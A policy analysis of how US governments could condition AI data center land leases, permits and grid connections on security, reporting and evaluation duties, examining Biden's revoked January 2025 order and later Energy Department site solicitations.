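# Conditioning Grid Access and Federal Sites for AI Data Centers on Safety Obligations

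## How do AI data centers get land and power?

An AI data center is a building, or more often a campus of buildings, that houses the specialized chips on which companies train AI models and run them for users. The industry measures its size by its electricity demand. One gigawatt would supply about 750,000 US homes, according to Osmonbekov's *AI wants electricity now. The electric grid needs years to catch up* (2026), and companies now plan single campuses at that scale. Gillett's *What's really slowing down the AI buildout* (2026) puts the peak demand of Stargate, a campus under construction in Abilene, Texas, at 1.2 gigawatts. OpenAI and one other company lead the wider project. In its policy paper *Build AI in America* (2025), OpenAI's competitor Anthropic expected to need 2 gigawatts for a single training run in 2027 and 5 gigawatts in 2028.

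Developers need permission from several public bodies and publicly regulated utilities to build data centers at this scale. Conditional access is the idea that a government should grant land, permits or power only to companies that accept duties meant to reduce risks from AI. President Biden tried a version of it on federal land in a January 2025 executive order, which President Trump revoked that July. Whether the idea can work depends a good deal on who grants each permission and how long developers wait for it.

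### From site to switch-on

A company that wants one gigawatt of power for a data center on private land in the United States starts by getting control of a site. Utilities count a company as having site control if it owns or leases enough land, or holds an option to buy or lease it (Thomas and Matevosyan 2026, *Interconnection Processes for Large Loads*). Texas Senate Bill 6, passed in 2025, requires proof of site control for any new load of 75 megawatts or more. A private landowner can refuse to sell or can set terms, as in any commercial deal. On a federal site, the landowner is a government agency. The Department of Energy has picked four of its own sites for AI campuses, and at one of them, Savannah River in South Carolina, the contractor Amentum is negotiating a lease for a one-gigawatt data center (Lyons-Burt 2026, *Can the Grid Keep Up With AI?*).

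Next, the county or city decides through zoning whether a data center may be built on the land. Anthropic describes state and local zoning as a multiyear process and one of the most common reasons energy projects fail, though the survey behind that claim covered wind and solar developers, and Anthropic has an interest in faster permits. More recently, *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles* (Martucci, 2026) listed local opposition, along with shortages of skilled labor and equipment, among the threats to even high-profile data center projects. Anthropic recommended leasing Defense and Energy Department land to developers partly because state and local zoning would not apply there.

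The project also needs environmental permits. Backup generators and gas turbines emit pollutants regulated under the Clean Air Act, and construction can be subject to the Clean Water Act or the Endangered Species Act. State agencies issue many of these permits under federal law. The National Environmental Policy Act requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of their own decisions, such as leasing out land or issuing a permit, and the review can take years. A developer who moves to a federal site to avoid county zoning may face this review instead.

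While the permits are pending, the company asks for power. Engineers call a customer of this size a large load. The threshold varies: Texas uses 75 megawatts, and the federal orders of June 2026 use 50. Interconnection, the process by which a large load joins the grid, has seven phases in its complete form, though Thomas and Matevosyan found the complete form at only a minority of utilities:

1. The company and the utility hold early talks about location and timing.
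2. The company files an application with technical data and a deposit.
3. The utility screens the request for obvious obstacles.
4. Engineers run a system impact study. They simulate the grid with the new load on it and look for overloaded lines, voltage problems and instability.
5. A facilities study turns the findings into designs for a substation and other upgrades.
6. The parties sign an interconnection agreement that fixes costs, schedule and operating requirements.
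7. Crews build and test the connection.

The utility that owns the wires usually runs this process. In much of the country, it now has to coordinate with a grid operator, a regional organization such as PJM that runs the high-voltage grid and its markets. Either can delay a project by finding that the grid cannot supply it safely. AI campuses are harder to study than steel mills or housing estates because AI training can cause grid oscillations that simpler simulations miss.

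Upgrades often take longer than studies. *Speed to Power* (Kahrl and Frick 2026) cites American Transmission Company's estimates of 6 to 18 months for planning and studies, then 18 to 60 months for construction that includes a line extension. The paper names construction as the slowest stage in one passage and studies in another, but the estimates suggest that construction is slower, at least where the site needs a new line. Part of the delay comes from waiting for hardware. Most manufacturers take two to four years to deliver large power transformers, according to the trade magazine Electrical Contractor. A new transmission line also needs a state utility commission's approval, which can add years.

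Dominion Energy, the main utility in Northern Virginia, reserves capacity for a customer who signs a letter authorizing construction. The customer puts down deposits for equipment with long delivery times and gets them back when the power is switched on, typically three years after the order. Before then, the customer must also sign an electric service agreement, or Dominion will not set a meter. The terms of these agreements are partly a public matter, because a utility serves its customers under a tariff, the rules and prices it has filed with its regulator. The company then tests its equipment and starts drawing power, usually in steps as it installs more chips.

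### How long the wait is

According to Thomas and Matevosyan, a new data center takes about two to three years to develop. An insurance executive told Osmonbekov that companies typically ask for power within two years, but the grid often cannot deliver it that quickly.

The most commonly quoted wait for a grid connection in Northern Virginia, the largest data center market in the world, is seven years. The figure goes back at least to 2024, when Axios (2024) reported Dominion's statement that new connections could take as long as seven years, up from three or four. Electrical Contractor now gives seven years as the average for a 100-megawatt connection there. Because this average matches the earlier maximum, it may be the old upper bound repeated as an average, and four to seven years is probably a safer estimate. Dominion also works through about ten large requests at a time and caps each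 project at 300 megawatts, according to the news site News From The States, so a gigawatt campus would presumably have to be split into several requests.

In March 2026, ERCOT, the main grid operator in Texas, had requests to connect more than 410 gigawatts of new load, though the highest demand it had ever served was 85.5 gigawatts. Data centers made up 88% of the projects. Much of this load will never materialize. Some developers file several applications for one facility because they cannot tell which utility will connect it fastest, and each extra application slows the studies for everyone else. New power plants that opened in the United States in 2025 also took a median of five years to go from requesting a connection to operating commercially.

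A company can instead build its own power plant at the data center, with or without a link to the public grid. For now, this on-site generation mostly uses natural gas. According to *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, a 2026 report by the International Energy Agency (IEA), a reliable on-site gas supply needs 30% to 70% more generating capacity than the data center's demand, so a one-gigawatt campus would need roughly 1.3 to 1.7 gigawatts. (The Savannah River plan has about 2 gigawatts.) Gas turbines are scarce, and the IEA is unsure that on-site generation is any faster at scale. It expects 15 to 27 gigawatts of on-site gas to power data centers by 2030, mostly in the United States, while most developers still prefer the grid. On-site generation avoids some approvals but adds others, because the plant needs its own permits.

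### Where a condition could attach

Anyone who can refuse a project can, at least in principle, approve it with conditions. Each step above involves a document that could include those conditions.

| Step | Who can say no | Where a condition could go |
|---|---|---|
| Site control | Landowner; on a federal site, the agency that manages it | Sale contract or lease |
| Zoning | County or city | Rezoning decision or development agreement |
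| Environmental permits | State agencies; federal agencies for their own land and permits | Permit, or the decision that follows a federal review |
| Load study | Utility, often with the grid operator | Rules on who may apply and what they must disclose |
| Grid upgrades | State commission, for new lines; utility | Commission approval or construction agreement |
| Service contract | Utility, under a tariff that its regulator oversees | Tariff or service agreement |
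| Switch-on and operation | Utility and grid operator | Operating requirements, including rules on disconnection |

The table overstates what these bodies can demand. A county that may reject a building over noise cannot therefore ask how the tenant stores its AI models, and a utility generally has to serve similar customers on similar terms. What each body can demand also depends largely on how US law divides authority over electricity between the federal government and the states. Most chances to refuse a project come before the site is switched on, when the developer has the most to lose from delay. Afterwards, a government has to rely on what it wrote into the lease, permit or contract. Some powers do apply to a running site. Under Senate Bill 6, ERCOT can require large loads to install equipment that lets it disconnect them remotely, but it may disconnect them this way only in grid emergencies.

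### Familiar conditions and safety obligations

Conditions on data centers are already common. Most of the recent ones protect other customers from paying for grid upgrades that a data center ordered and then did not use. *Efforts to curb data center speculation gain ground across the US* (Martucci, 2026) describes the spread of special tariffs for large loads, meant to weed out speculative projects. In Texas, applicants pay a study fee of at least $100,000 and commit money to transmission construction. *FERC Sets June Deadline to Rewrite Large-Load Grid Rules* (Power Magazine, 2026) lists the president's Ratepayer Protection Pledge of March 2026 among several initiatives to accommodate new demand while shielding customers from sudden bill increases. Other conditions concern reliability, such as an agreement to cut consumption when the grid is short of power. Air permits limit emissions,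 and states often tie tax breaks to a minimum number of jobs.

A safety obligation is any duty on a data center's owner, operator or tenant that is meant to reduce risks from AI. Unlike the conditions above, it addresses what the chips compute or who might steal the result. There are three kinds.

A security obligation is a duty to protect model weights, chips and facilities against theft, sabotage and insider threats. Model weights are the learned numbers that make up an AI model, and whoever copies them can run the model. For example, an operator might have to set up its systems so that no single employee can copy the weights out of the building.

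A reporting obligation is a duty to tell a government about computing capacity, training runs, investors or incidents. For example, an operator might have to notify a federal office whenever a tenant starts a training run above a certain size. Utilities already collect other kinds of information from customers requesting grid connections. Texas law makes large customers disclose similar requests they have filed elsewhere, if those could lead them to change or drop the project, and report any substantial backup generation.

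An evaluation obligation requires a developer to let a government body test its models for dangerous capabilities or behavior. For example, a developer might have to give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office in the US Commerce Department, access to each new model before release so that CAISI can check whether the model helps people build biological weapons.

### The basic argument

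In its simplest form, the argument for conditional access is that a company in a hurry will accept duties in return for speed, provided that the government really controls the speed. Suppose a month of earlier operation is worth *V* to the company, the government can bring switch-on forward by *m* months, and the duties cost *C*. The company should accept if

*m* × *V* > *C*.

Suppose, for illustration, that each month saved is worth $200 million to a company and a security program costs $600 million. The company then gains from any deal that saves it more than three months. The variable *m* is the time saved compared with the company's next best option, which could be on-site generation or a site in another state.

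There is decent evidence that developers will accept conditions to get power sooner. Some customers can already do so by taking a provisional connection, under which the utility may interrupt their supply when the grid is strained. In December 2025 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate transmission and wholesale electricity sales, ordered the grid operator PJM to create new services for data centers next to power plants, including for those willing to limit what they draw from the grid. This precedent applies only partly to safety obligations. Accepting interruptions makes a customer easier to connect because the grid no longer has to meet its full demand when it is most strained. Guarding model weights does not reduce the grid capacity a data center needs, so the government would have to speed up access in another way, such as a quicker permit, an earlier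 place in the queue or a federal site with power already nearby.

Several parts of the argument need testing, including whether a government controls whatever is delaying a project. If the project is waiting for a transformer or for electricians, a faster permit saves no time and *m* is close to zero. Control is also spread across different bodies, and the one holding up a project (often a utility or a county) may have neither the legal power nor the desire to impose duties about AI.

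It is also unclear whether officials would ever withhold faster grid connections. On June 18, 2026, FERC ordered the six grid operators under its jurisdiction to justify or reform their rules for connecting large users, so that these users can connect sooner. If reforms like this speed up connections for everyone, regardless of their security, officials will have less to offer in exchange for better security.

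It is also unclear whether the duties would bind the right company. The firm that signs the lease or power contract may be a landlord, and the firm that trains the model may be its tenant or its tenant's customer. The duties also have to remain binding for years after the developer has received its site or grid connection, and cutting off a gigawatt campus at that point would be a drastic response to a missed report.

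## What did the January 2025 executive order require?

President Biden signed Executive Order 14141 on January 14, 2025, six days before he left office. He directed the Defense and Energy Departments to lease land to companies for AI data centers and to include security, reporting and evaluation obligations in the leases. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025), gives instructions only to federal agencies. A company took on obligations only if it won a competition for a federal site and signed a lease, so a competitor using the same chips on private land had none under the order.

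### What the government offered

The two departments had less than three years to get from choosing land to running data centers at full power:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| February 28, 2025 | Defense and Energy each identify at least three sites, "if possible" |
| March 15, 2025 | The Interior Department identifies land for clean power plants to serve them |
| March 31, 2025 | Defense and Energy open a competition; bids close within 30 days |
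| June 30, 2025 | Both departments announce winners and finish a framework for the leases |
| End of 2025 | Agencies aim to have issued every permit needed for construction |
| January 1, 2026 | Target for starting construction |
| January 14, 2026 | The Defense Department issues security regulations for its sites |
| December 31, 2027 | Target for full-capacity operation |

Each lease would state target dates for construction and operation, and the order set no penalty for missing them. *New Executive Order Outlines Program to Lease Federal Sites* (2025), a client note from the law firm Gibson Dunn, called the timeline ambitious for projects that often take years to permit. Given the wait for large transformers, going from groundbreaking to full power in two years would have been quick even on a site with a strong grid connection.

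A tenant would pay fair market value for the land, plus the cost of the agencies' environmental reviews, any transmission lines the data center needed, and its eventual decommissioning. The tenant stood to save time, because agencies had to give the permits priority and assign staff to the environmental reviews. The Defense Department also had to carry out one general study of AI data centers that later reviews of individual sites could build on. The Energy Department had to work with nearby utilities on connecting the sites by the end of 2027. It could also buy and resell transformers to encourage American manufacturers to expand.

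The federal government controlled only part of that time. The order's definition of "agency" excluded independent regulators such as FERC, and the Energy Department could do little more than talk to the utilities about their connection schedules. Gibson Dunn also found that the order did not address local distribution grids, which states mostly regulate, or speed up the many non-federal permits that new transmission lines would probably need.

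Biden also sped up permitting for AI data centers on private land. Every federal permitting agency had to appoint staff for AI projects, and the Army Corps of Engineers had to look for existing nationwide permits that could cover data center construction. These benefits came with no safety obligations. They probably saved a developer much less time than a federal site would have, but they reduced the advantage of choosing a federal site.

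### A definition without megawatts

The leases were for a "frontier AI data center". Section 3(m) defines this as one that a company could use, within a reasonable time frame, to develop an AI model that roughly matches or exceeds the state of the art in either performance or the computing resources used to develop it. The White House's *President Biden Issues Executive Order to Advance U.S. Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, a fact sheet from the same day, described the sites as "gigawatt-scale", but the definition contains no figure for size or power.

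The text does not explain this choice, but the reason is probably that the safety obligations were about who could steal models and what those models could do. Electricity demand is a poor guide to either, since a hundred megawatts of storage servers, for example, cannot train a frontier model.

A fixed number would also have gone out of date quickly. *Special Compute Zones*, a proposal from the think tank Institute for Progress, says OpenAI reportedly trained GPT-4, released in 2023, on a cluster drawing about 30 megawatts. Parvini (2025), in *Biden signs AI order to allow energy resources to be built quickly*, reported that Tarun Chhabra, Biden's coordinator for technology and national security, expected leading developers to want as much as 5 gigawatts for training by around 2028. A 100-megawatt threshold would have missed the GPT-4 cluster, and by 2028 it would have covered many buildings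 far below the frontier. The definition allows either performance or computing resources as the measure, so it also covers a developer who matches the best models with far less computing.

The drawback of this approach is that somebody has to judge what "approximately" and "a reasonable time frame" mean. A utility can meter megawatts, but it cannot easily tell whether a building could produce a state-of-the-art model. This mattered less on federal land than it would in a grid queue, because the two departments picked the sites and tenants and could settle doubtful cases as they came up. President Trump's order of July 2025, which revoked Biden's, has a different purpose and a simpler test. It offers financial support to, among others, data centers that need more than 100 megawatts of new load, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Accelerates Federal Permitting of Data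 Center Infrastructure* (2025).

The definition also moved with the state of the art, so a building that could train a leading model in 2027 might no longer qualify in 2032. Some of the safety terms applied only to parties owning or operating *frontier* AI data centers, and a tenant could have argued that those terms lapsed once its building fell behind. The departments could have prevented this by fixing the building's status on the day the lease was signed, but the order didn't require it.

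### Security and training plans in the bid

The first safety-relevant duties applied to bidders. Section 4(e) required each one to submit a plan describing the frontier AI training it proposed to do at the site, and a plan for "lab-security measures", including rules on which people and materials could enter. The definition of these measures is broad, covering steps against physical, cyber and other threats to the data center's operation and to the integrity and secrecy of the information stored there.

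The training plan was the closest the order came to making companies report on training runs. But companies had to submit it only once, before the lease, and did not have to update it. A company could have described one model in its bid and trained a much larger one three years later without telling anybody.

Security was then one of sixteen criteria for choosing the winners, listed in Section 4(g). Criterion (iv) covered the applicant's proposed safety and security measures and its ability to carry them out. The others included financing, the quality of the planned AI training, energy and water efficiency, labor standards, construction experience and the effect on competition. The order did not rank the criteria, so an applicant with mediocre security could have won on the strength of its financing and power supply unless the departments chose to set a minimum for security. Criterion (vi)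 also gave credit for plans to commercialize or deploy what the company developed at the site, explicitly including model weights. A company could meet this criterion securely by selling access to a model while guarding its weights, but the criterion would have favored a developer that planned to publish its weights just as much as one that planned to protect them.

### Safety terms in the lease

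Section 4(h) lists ten things the lease or contract terms had to accomplish. Four of them, items (iv) to (vii), concern safety at least in part.

Section 4(h)(iv) required the tenant to follow technical standards for cyber, physical and supply-chain security. These had to protect facilities, equipment, data and other property, including model weights, that anyone developed, modified, used or stored at the site. Read literally, the clause covers weights trained at the site even after the company copies them to a data center in another state, which is a much stronger duty than guarding a building. The Commerce Department was to choose the standards, acting through the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and its AI Safety Institute, now called CAISI. It had to pick from "available" standards, and the clause does not specify what kind of attacker they should stop. The institute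 also had to write new security guidelines for frontier AI training, which could have raised the standard later.

**Model evaluations, 4(h)(v).** The owner or operator of a frontier AI data center had to sign a memorandum of understanding with the Commerce Department, acting through the AI Safety Institute. The memorandum was "to facilitate collaborative research and evaluations" on models developed, modified, run or stored at the site, to assess national-security and other significant risks. Because the clause covers models run or stored at the site, a model trained elsewhere would not have been exempt. The order leaves the substance of the memorandum to the parties and does not specify how much access the testers would get, or whether they would see a model before its release.

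**Investors and other participants, 4(h)(vi).** Tenants had to report on the investments and financial capital behind the site's infrastructure and the AI models operating in it, to the extent officials needed this to judge national-security risks. They also had to limit any person's involvement when the Secretary of Defense or Energy deemed it appropriate on national-security grounds. This is probably the toughest of the four clauses, because an official could name a party and the tenant would have to act. It covers the "use" of AI models at the site as well as investment, so on a literal reading a Secretary could have told a tenant to restrict a particular customer.

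Section 4(h)(vii) required tenants to work with the government on regular assessments of the national-security implications of models developed on federal sites. Where appropriate, tenants also had to commit to giving the government access to those models for national-security uses, on terms no worse than market rates. The clause is therefore partly about safety and partly about procurement. According to the White House fact sheet, the evaluations would look for risks to safety and security and for ways the models could advance national-security goals. A model that is very good at finding software flaws would be both a risk and an asset, and the order does not specify which finding should prevail.

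These clauses required tenants to disclose who was paying, but not how much computing capacity they had installed, when they started a large training run, or whether someone had broken in. The departments could have added these reporting duties under their general power to set lease terms, and the security standards might have required incident reports.

### Security regulations with penalties

Section 4(i) gave the Defense Department a year to issue regulations with "heightened safeguards" for computing hardware on its sites. The regulations had to incorporate the high-impact standards of FedRAMP, the federal program that vets cloud services before agencies use them. They also had to provide for "appropriate penalties consistent with applicable authorities", the only mention of penalties in the order. The department had to review the regulations at least once a year. The Energy Department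 had to impose essentially the same requirements on its own sites, as far as the law allowed.

An apparent drafting error makes the scope of section 4(i) unclear. The regulations were supposed to implement or build on "subsection 4(g)(iv)", which is the selection criterion about security. The drafters probably meant 4(h)(iv), the lease term about security standards. They seem to have made the same mistake in 4(h)(iii), which cites (g)(ii) for the clean-power requirement when that requirement is in (h)(ii). If the drafters did mean the lease term, the penalties could have covered the protection of model weights as well as hardware. On the literal wording, a tenant would have had a decent argument that they covered only hardware.

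The timing was also awkward, because companies had to bid before they knew *C*, the cost of the duties. Bids would have closed around the end of April 2025. The framework for the leases was due two months later, and the Defense Department's regulations were due two weeks after the target date for starting construction. A winning bidder could still have declined to sign the lease, but the regulations might have arrived after it had begun to build.

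### How firm was the wording?

Nearly every duty in the order has a qualifier, some more important than others. Phrases such as "consistent with applicable law" are routine. That phrase mostly restates an existing limit, because a president cannot use an executive order to give an agency powers that Congress has not granted.

Other qualifiers gave the departments discretion. They had to require the ten lease terms only as far as their legal powers allowed, and only where doing so was consistent with national defense, national security or the public interest. The bidding requirements and selection criteria applied only as far as the Secretaries agreed that each one promoted those goals. So a Secretary who thought that a memorandum with the AI Safety Institute did not serve the public interest could have left it out and still claimed to be following the order. Nobody outside the government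 could have used the order to challenge that decision in court, because under section 11 it creates no enforceable rights against the United States.

Biden's appointees, who might have used this discretion sparingly, had only six days left in office, and every deadline fell under the next administration. The law firm Foley (2025) found the order so detailed that it might seem to have been originally intended as legislation, but expected it to have no practical effect because Trump's cabinet would ignore it if Trump did not revoke it.

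The evaluation terms would have been weak even under a sympathetic administration. If the AI Safety Institute had tested a model at a federal site and found that it gave serious help to someone building a biological weapon, the order would not have made that result a ground for delaying the model's release, pausing its training or ending the lease. No clause made operating the data center conditional on passing a test, or even completing one. The ten lease terms also gave the government no right to inspect the site. The memorandum could have addressed some of these gaps, but a developer could have refused a proposed condition by pointing to the word "collaborative".

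One reason to start with collaborative testing is that evaluators in early 2025 were still working out which tests were informative. A binding pass mark based on a poor test could have stopped harmless models and let dangerous ones through. Developers might also have been unwilling to spend billions of dollars on a data center that could be shut down if a model failed a test. But the order would have given the government information about dangerous models without any new power to act on it.

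The order also leaves unclear whom the terms would have bound. It uses "non-Federal parties" for private companies that enter into a contract with the Defense or Energy Department. An AI developer that rented the building from such a company would not be a non-Federal party unless it also signed a contract with the department. The drafters clearly expected such arrangements, because the selection criteria mention training by "third-party partners" and the framework could not require a site's owner and operator to be the same company. A landlord could therefore have signed a memorandum promising to facilitate evaluations of a tenant's model that it had no right to access. The usual remedy is a flow-down clause, which requires the signer to impose the same duty on its tenants and subcontractors. The departments could have added one, but the ten terms do not include it.

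### Did the lease carry too many aims?

The remaining lease terms had little to do with risks from AI. Besides the target dates, tenants had to:

- procure enough new clean power to match the data center's use hour by hour, and explore further sources such as geothermal energy;
- pay all the costs of the project, including costs that utilities incurred because of it;
- buy an appropriate share of their advanced chips from US factories as far as practicable, or carry out an approved plan to start using such chips;
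- plan to offer spare computing capacity to startups and small firms.

Labor standards, such as paying prevailing wages, were a factor in choosing winners, though they do not appear among the ten lease terms.

Just Security's *Unpacking the Biden Administration's Executive Order on AI Infrastructure* warned that the order's long list of criteria could favor large technology companies with the resources to comply, and that the added burdens might deter private investment altogether. The concern about favoring large companies seems less serious, since few small companies can pay for a gigawatt campus under any rules. The order also required the departments to choose at least one bid from a consortium of small or medium-sized organizations, if they received a qualified one.

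The second worry depends on which duties were burdensome. The federal program that subsidized chip factories under the CHIPS Act of 2022 faced the same criticism. Ezra Klein had used the phrase "everything-bagel liberalism" for programs that pile many goals onto one project, and a common example was the childcare plan that large CHIPS applicants had to submit. Three founding members of the CHIPS office answered the charge in Statecraft's *Did the CHIPS "Everything Bagel"...Work?*. Mike Schmidt, the office's first employee, recalled spending hundreds of hours negotiating with companies, with perhaps 30 minutes on childcare. Applicants pushed back much harder on cybersecurity, operational security and the use of Chinese equipment. The other major problem came from rules that an outside body controlled, such as a wage law under which a company might have to trace 20,000 workers who had already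 left the site.

The three were defending their own program, and they had $39 billion to give away, whereas the tenant of a federal site would pay full price. Even so, their account suggests that the number of aims is a poor measure of the burden. A plan for sharing spare computing capacity would probably have been a small burden on a tenant. The security terms might have caused considerable difficulty even in a lease that contained nothing else, particularly because NIST would choose the standards while Defense or Energy negotiated the lease.

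Unlike the other terms, the clean-power term could use up the time that the government was offering, because new power plants also wait years to connect to the grid. In the earlier illustration, each month saved is worth $200 million and a security program costs $600 million. A federal site that saves twelve months is therefore worth $2.4 billion, four times the cost of the program. If waiting for new clean power takes up ten of those months, the site is worth only $400 million, and the company should turn it down because the program costs more than that.

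The drafters tried to limit such delays. They told the departments to favor sites near planned power plants that had a signed interconnection agreement but no buyer for their electricity. They also counted gas plants that capture at least 90% of their carbon dioxide as clean energy. But Axios' *Biden AI plan leaves unresolved questions about natural gas' role* (2025) reported that the role of gas was still unsettled, and IFP listed the clean-power rule among the order's main gaps. The requirement to use US-made chips could also have caused delays if American factories could not supply enough, although tenants had to meet it only "to the maximum extent practicable."

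Trump revoked Biden's order before any lease under it existed, so no company ever had to decide whether the deal was worth it. On April 7, 2025, a week after the competition was due to open, the Energy Department issued a request for information instead. The request named 16 possible sites and was largely consistent with Biden's order, according to the law firm Perkins Coie (2025). Technology industry groups had welcomed the order in January, as Parvini reported, but their support doesn't show that any company would have signed a 5-gigawatt lease under it.

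The extra aims also had political effects, though their net effect is hard to judge. They gave people who cared little about model weights more reason to support the order than safety terms alone would have. Senator Sheldon Whitehouse, who had warned Biden the month before against fast-tracking data centers, praised the order for recognizing the risks to the grid and the climate. Some groups wanted to go further. The AI Now Institute's *Enact Enforceable Conditions on Data Center Development on Federal Land and Waters* calls for binding renewable-energy requirements and full participation in state utility processes.

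The climate terms, however, made the order an obvious target. It mentions "clean power" a dozen times, according to Roll Call's *Biden opens federal land for AI development* (2025), and it resembled other climate measures that Trump had already said he would revoke. When he revoked it, the White House complained in its fact sheet of "pages of DEI and climate requirements" but did not object to the security or evaluation terms. This is weak evidence that the safety terms were revoked because of the terms around them. Trump had also promised to repeal Biden's 2023 order on AI safety, arguing that it hindered innovation, so he might well have scrapped even a shorter lease that named the AI Safety Institute.

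## What have federal sites required since the order was revoked?

On July 23, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14318, which revoked Biden's order and offered faster permits and financial support to large data centers. The Energy Department has since invited developers onto several of its sites. At Oak Ridge in Tennessee, it required bidders to submit a security plan and disclose their foreign ties, but it asked nothing about the safety of the AI models they would train or run there.

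### What Executive Order 14318 offers

The order *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025) covers AI data centers that need more than 100 megawatts of new load and the components they depend on, such as power lines, gas turbines and chips. A project qualifies for help if its sponsor commits at least $500 million, if it adds more than 100 megawatts of load, if it "protects national security", or if one of four cabinet secretaries designates it. A data center below 100 megawatts doesn't meet the order's definition, so the $500 million test matters mainly for component projects such as a transformer factory.

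The Commerce Department must set up a financial support program, which could include loans, grants, tax incentives and agreements to buy a project's output. Agencies must look for ways to shorten environmental reviews. For example, the order presumes that funding less than half of a project's cost is too small a federal role to require a review. The federal permitting council can also place projects in FAST-41, a program that coordinates and publishes agencies' timetables. According to Data Center Frontier's *Build Fast, Pay Your Way* (2026), in April 2026 a QTS building at Richmond Technology Park became the first data center in the program.

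Developers can now get most of these benefits on private land too, so the federal government has less to offer in exchange for safety obligations on its own sites.

The revocation ended every safety obligation in Biden's order, including the lease terms on model weights, evaluations and investors. The new order doesn't replace any of them. A project can qualify by protecting national security, but one that qualifies by size doesn't have to show that it does so.

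The order leaves one way for safety testing to affect who gets federal land. The Energy and Interior Departments must consult the Commerce Department about which sponsors should receive land before granting it to a company. CAISI is part of Commerce, so Commerce officials could advise against a developer that refuses testing, though the order does not direct them to.

### What the AI Action Plan kept

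The White House published its AI Action Plan on the day Trump signed the order. The plan kept some security aims for data centers but did not make them conditions of access to land or power. It called for keeping foreign adversaries' technology out of the infrastructure used to develop frontier AI. It also asked the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies and NIST, including CAISI, to work with industry to write technical standards for high-security data centers. Those standards were for military and intelligence use, so a commercial campus on federal land would not automatically have to meet them.

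The plan also kept model evaluations, assigning CAISI to assess frontier models for national-security risks in partnership with their developers. But the administration separated this testing from the leases, so a company's cooperation with CAISI does not formally affect whether it gets a federal site.

### From 16 sites to four

The Energy Department had named 16 candidate sites in April 2025 and hoped to have data centers running on some of them by the end of 2027. On July 24, the day after the new order, it chose Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina. *DOE Announces Site Selection for AI Data Center and Energy Infrastructure Development* suggested that the department could select partners by the end of that year. The department invited bids for Idaho on September 8, for Oak Ridge and Savannah River on September 30, and for Paducah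 on November 4.

Perkins Coie's *Department of Energy Solicits Proposals for AI Data Centers and Co-located Power* describes terms that the four solicitations share. The department leases the land "as is", and the company builds, operates and eventually removes the data center. The company must also plan for new power generation, either as part of the project or through a partner, and arrange its own grid connection. An Energy Department lease therefore doesn't give the company priority in a utility's queue. Perkins Coie considered grid connections and transmission the projects' largest potential weaknesses, and it called the extent of federal fast-tracking a critical unanswered question.

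### What the department asked bidders

The most detailed requirements are in the Department of Energy's *Request for Proposal No. DE-ORR-0037830* (2025), the solicitation for Oak Ridge. The table compares them with those in the department's shorter announcements for the other three sites.

| Subject | Oak Ridge request for proposals | Announcements for Idaho, Paducah and Savannah River |
|---|---|---|
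| Site security | Tenant follows department security rules during construction and fences the land if told to; officials may enter at reasonable times, or at any time in an emergency | At Savannah River, any lease depends on safety and security evaluations |
| Cybersecurity | Security plan for cyber, physical and supply-chain risks; reviews throughout the lease | No requirement listed |
| Foreign ownership | US company with majority domestic ownership and control; disclosure of foreign ties, with changes reported within 15 business days | Invitations addressed to US companies |
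| Cost | Tenant pays for site preparation, utilities and permits; project must be viable without federal contributions, though federal loans are possible | Companies build and operate the projects and arrange grid connections |
| Decommissioning | Tenant removes buildings and restores the land, with a bond to cover demolition and restoration | Companies are responsible for decommissioning |
| AI models | No requirement for training plans, evaluations or protection of model weights | No requirement listed |

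The Oak Ridge security plan resembles the security term in Biden's order, which also covered cyber, physical and supply-chain risks. In some ways it is firmer. The department can demand changes to the plan during the lease and can terminate the lease if the tenant cannot adequately reduce a serious risk. Officials can also enter the property, whereas Biden's ten lease terms included no right of inspection. (Entering a building would not by itself let them see a model or its training records.)

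The department decides whether the plan would protect model weights. The plan has to cover "other security risks associated with the Project", and a theft of weights could reasonably count as one. The department intended to tailor the final plan to the tenant's activities, so it could have asked more of a company training frontier models than of one storing data. But it also intended to tailor the plan to the needs of the site, which is next to a national laboratory, and to rely on unnamed "existing standards". A bidder could probably have met these requirements with ordinary corporate cybersecurity and good perimeter fencing.

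The foreign-ownership terms are stricter. Bidders must certify that no participant is an "entity of concern", a category in the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 that includes companies on several US government blacklists. The department also reviews every proposal for undue foreign influence and continues to monitor the project after signing. If it finds a risk, it can require a person or company to leave the project, and the bidder cannot appeal the result of the review. Biden's order had a similar clause on investors and other participants, but it also covered people using AI models at the site. The revocation ended the duties specific to AI models, but screening of owners and partners continues, at least at Oak Ridge.

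Two of the department's questions related indirectly to AI models. Bidders had to explain how they would get the most AI training or inference out of their power supply. They also had to describe who would use the data center and for how long, and give a backup plan in case a major customer left. The department wanted to judge efficiency and financial stability. An official reading the answers might have learned that a frontier developer planned to use the site, but not what it intended to train.

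Security also counted for little in the scoring. The rent and other benefits to the government, together with the bidder's finances, outweighed everything else. The security plan was one of 17 parts of the project plan, which tied for the least important of the five factors. The department also considered a bidder's willingness to follow site security rules under a separate, somewhat more important factor. Excellent security would rarely have won the competition for a bidder, although the department could reject a bid that posed an unacceptable risk on any factor, including because of poor security.

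The department kept some ability to add safety obligations later. The final lease would set the tenant's reporting duties, and the tenant could not sublet without written approval. If an AI developer wanted to rent space from the winning bidder, the department could have asked for protection of model weights or testing by CAISI before approving the sublease. But a developer that bought computing as a cloud service might not have needed a sublease, and so could have avoided this check.

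### Savannah River as a test case

The same questions arise in a current negotiation over the Savannah River site, which once produced plutonium and tritium for weapons. The site belongs to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that maintains the US nuclear arsenal. The agency offered ten tracts covering 3,103 acres and expected to lease about 250 to 450 acres, according to its *NNSA Seeks Proposals for AI Data Centers, Energy Projects* (2025). It first set a deadline in early December, then accepted bids until January 9, 2026, according to a listing of the Department of Energy's *Request for Proposals* (2025).

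On July 20, 2026, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) chose the contractor Amentum to negotiate a phased lease. NNSA's *NNSA Selects Amentum for AI Data Center and Energy Project* (2026) describes a 1-gigawatt data center with about 2 gigawatts of on-site generation, starting with natural gas and moving to nuclear power. Amentum does not yet have a lease and still has to agree on terms, obtain permits and pass the safety and security evaluations. NNSA's stated aims are to build quickly, add power to the grid and speed up the development of AI infrastructure, and none of them concerns the security or testing of AI models.

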